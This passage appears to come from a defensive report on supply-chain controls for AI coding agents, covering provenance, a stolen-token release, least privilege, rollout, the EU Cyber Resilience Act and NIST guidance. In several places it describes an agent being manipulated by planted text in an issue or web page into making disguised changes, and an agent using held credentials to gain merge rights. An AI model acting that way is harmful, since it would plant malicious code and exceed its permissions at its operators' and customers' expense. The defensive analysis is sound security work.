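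If three approvals seem excessive for a date bug, the developer can reduce them to one by describing the bug in their own words to a new agent session that doesn't read the issue, and asking for a fix without new packages. The policy therefore encourages people to give agents less untrusted text, which seems better than encouraging them to hide that they used one.

The policy protects the main branch and production but not the developer's laptop, where the package's code ran before anyone proposed a merge. In this example the code did no harm until it ran on a production machine, but an attacker could as easily have used it to steal the developer's credentials.

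### A release published with a stolen token

In the second case, an attacker finds an old npm token on a developer's laptop and uses it to publish version 2.4.1 of the payments company's client library. The company's merge and deployment rules never run, because the attacker uploads the file straight to the registry. Any protection has to come from the registry or customers. The table assumes a customer who requires the same build and source evidence and the same three-day wait.

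| Check | What it reports | Is it true? | Is the release stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry login | The uploader held a valid token for this package | Yes | No |
| File hash | The file is the one that the registry lists | Yes | No |
| Build provenance | There is none | Yes | Refused |
| Build provenance, if the attacker forges it | BuildCo built the file from the company's repository | No | Refused, because the signer isn't BuildCo |
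| Source provenance | There is no commit to check | Yes | Refused |
| Review and session record | Nothing, because nobody proposed a change | Not applicable | No |
| Package age | The release is two hours old | Yes | Held for three days |

The policy works much better here than in the date fix. The attacker has skipped the usual process, so evidence is missing or doesn't match, whereas a manipulated agent goes through the whole process and leaves a complete set of true records.

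Customers who check only the hash will still install version 2.4.1. The company can protect them too by switching to trusted publishing and setting npm to refuse stored tokens for the package.

A token taken from inside the release job, as at TanStack, is harder to deal with because the build provenance is then genuine and names a properly reviewed commit. SLSA states that no attestation policy can recover from this. The waiting period might still help, and the level 3 rule would help if the company has graded the builder correctly.

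### Limits that work when nobody notices

Since a well-disguised change can pass every check, the company also needs to limit what the change, and the agent behind it, can do.

An agent that writes code needs to read the repository, push to its own branches and open pull requests. It doesn't need to merge, publish, approve, deploy or change its own permissions. If it lacks those rights, an attacker who manipulates it still needs a person to accept the result. The agent's machine also shouldn't hold a developer's credentials, since the agent could use them to gain those rights.

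The company can divide the release process in the same way. One job builds and tests the software, which involves running a lot of third-party code, so it has no permission to request a publishing token. A second job receives the finished file and uploads it without running any project code. Malware in the tests has no token to steal, though it could still alter the file before the second job receives it. Neither job should be able to read the signing key, as build level 3 already requires. For Google's commercial version of its deployment check, Lees and Chuvakin recommend separate cloud projects for the policy, the signers and the attestations. With suitable permissions, this separation prevents someone who can add an attestation from also rewriting the rule that requires it.

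Permissions in the running system may be the most effective limit for the payments company. Borg gives each service only the access its identity requires. The company could move the rule on where payments may go into a small separate service with its own repository and owners, and let only that service release money. If an agent working on the retry code then loosened a check in the client, the separate service would still block any payment that broke the rule.

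**Staged rollout.** The company can release a new version to a small share of its traffic first and increase the share gradually. Suppose the company handles 10,000 payments an hour and takes six hours to notice a fault. A full release would affect 60,000 payments, while a release to 1% of traffic would affect about 600. This works for faults that show up quickly. Code that stays inactive for a month, or that misdirects only payments with a certain reference number, will look healthy throughout the rollout.

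Monitoring should cover outcomes as well as errors. Regardless of what the code contains, it should raise an alarm when a payment goes to an account that no customer has approved, or when a program that should only format dates connects to an unfamiliar server. Both alarms work even if nobody knows that an agent was involved.

With keyless signing, the company can't revoke a release by cancelling a key, because the certificate expired minutes after the release and the log entry is permanent. It instead has to add the bad artifact's hash, its commit or the harmful package to a blocklist used by its policy. If intruders controlled a builder for a week, the company has to list the builder's name and those dates. It also has to cancel any stolen tokens and ask the registry to remove the release.

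Adding software to a blocked list doesn't stop copies that are already running, because a Kubernetes admission controller acts only when somebody asks to start or change something. Those copies continue until the company replaces them. Google's daily check would find such jobs, but its system only notifies the owners, who then have to act. The company will want an automatic stop for a version that is sending money to a thief.

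Rolling a service back to an earlier version is quick only if the company has kept that version and can still run it with current data. The earlier version should also pass today's policy, because it may contain the same bad commit or an old vulnerability, which an attacker could reintroduce through an unchecked rollback. Rolling back doesn't recover stolen credentials or misdirected payments.

### What law and official guidance require

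The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the strongest legal requirement here. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market, so it probably covers the payments company's client library. The Act has been in force since December 2024. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and its main obligations will apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

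The Act's text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to take due care that third-party components don't compromise the product, including open-source components that nobody supplied commercially. From December 2027, the payments company will therefore have to answer for the date package, even though someone else wrote it.

Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security, including those that have introduced malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or could do so. The manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of the incident to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due a month after that notification and must give the threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. If a planted web page misled an agent, session records may be the only way the manufacturer can find that out in time.

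It is less clear whether a company must report a manipulated change that reviewers catch before release. The Act's words "capable of leading to" could cover it. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, reads the Act more narrowly and counts incidents confined to development only if they could compromise products in use. The Act also defines a "near miss" separately from an incident, which suggests that a change stopped at merge usually needn't be reported. That reasoning doesn't apply if an agent's stolen credentials still work, because the product is still at risk.

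The Act applies to the result, whatever the cause, and doesn't require manufacturers to record what an assistant read or to review the assistant's changes differently. More detailed requirements will come from technical standards, the first of which appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

In the United States, the main reference is the *Secure Software Development Framework* from NIST, the government's standards institute. It recommends that producers protect code from tampering, review it, give customers a way to verify releases and keep provenance records for components. In July 2024, NIST published the final version of a companion document for AI, SP 800-218A, which adds practices for people who develop AI models, such as checking the integrity of training data. These practices address poisoned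 models, but not an uncompromised model that follows malicious instructions in an issue. SP 800-218A sets no separate rules for AI-written code because NIST assumes that developers will check all code for vulnerabilities before using it.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision published in December 2025. According to a NIST presentation, it adds two practices, one on continually improving a company's development process and one on making updates robust and reliable. The second could support staged rollout and rollback. NIST had planned to finish the revision by the end of March 2026, but in May its website still listed version 1.1 as the final version.

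The federal government no longer requires all its software suppliers to state that they follow secure development practices. Under two earlier memoranda, agencies had to obtain that statement on a form called an attestation. It was a company's promise about its methods and contained no evidence about a particular file. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) ended that policy on 23 January and left each agency's head responsible for the security of the products the agency uses.

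The new memorandum criticises the old system as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). The criticism is partly fair, since a signed form wouldn't have stopped either attack in the tables above. But agencies may still ask for the form or a software bill of materials, and Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers, who may now face different demands from different agencies.

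In April 2024, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on deploying AI systems. It recommends verifying artifacts with signatures and checksums, and screening input to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This is sensible advice for anyone running a coding agent, but the guidance is about protecting the AI system and doesn't set rules for accepting the code it writes.

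### What the checks cost

Google has shown that deployment checks can work on a very large scale. Its Borg system launches more than four billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin. But Google acknowledges that adoption was easier because most of its teams already shared one repository and one build system, and were used to code review. Google began with a few service owners who volunteered, then found someone in each product group to take responsibility. The checking system also automated some checks required by financial-reporting law, which gave teams another reason to adopt it.

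Google first ran its policies in a mode that only reported violations. That avoided breaking anything, but its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Lees and Chuvakin say that for new projects Google now uses this mode only briefly before blocking violations. For companies with existing systems, they recommend reporting first, then requiring provenance from the trusted build platform, and adding other checks later.

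Sylva, a smaller open-source project that develops cloud software for telecoms operators, faces different obstacles. In OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026), two Sylva members report that the project signs and verifies its operating-system images and publishes provenance for them. It hasn't finished attestations for several other kinds of artifact. Sylva is aiming for SLSA build level 3, but GitLab's build machines don't fully support it yet. Packages that contain other packages are its hardest problem, because each component needs its own evidence.

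Human review is likely to be the payments company's largest continuing cost. Suppose it merges 2,000 changes a week, averaging 100 lines, and 15% of them come from sessions that read text any outsider could have written. Those 300 changes each need an extra reviewer. At 200 lines an hour, the extra review takes 150 hours a week, or nearly four full-time jobs. If another 30% of changes had no session record, it would take 300 more hours a week. Keeping the recorder running and keeping untrusted text away from agents that don't need it would both be much cheaper.

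### The burden on volunteers

Many maintainers of open-source packages work alone and unpaid, and they have good reason to object when companies ask them for more evidence. A lone maintainer can't meet a two-person rule, and pressure to find a second reviewer could make a project less safe by encouraging its maintainer to promote a helpful stranger, which is how Jia Tan gained control of xz releases. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports OpenSSF's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and unready for it.

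The objection is strong against human review, written policies and security questionnaires, because those take time every week. It is weaker against build provenance, which trusted publishing can generate automatically once a maintainer has set it up.

The Cyber Resilience Act places most of the duty on manufacturers. It also defines open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give projects sustained support. A steward must be a legal person, so an individual can't be one. But an individual can be a manufacturer, even of a free product, so a maintainer who earns money from a project may be unsure which rules apply. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 addresses when open-source software falls within the Act.

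Even maintainers outside the Act may hear from companies that want help with their own compliance. Most of the open-source packages Sylva uses have no signatures or attestations, so it scans them itself, patches them where necessary and signs a record of its checks. This takes time, and Sylva's members call signing and attesting outside images the most painful part of the work. The payments company could do the same for the packages it depends on most, which may spare their volunteer maintainers another questionnaire. When it finds a vulnerability in one, the Act will require it to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written.
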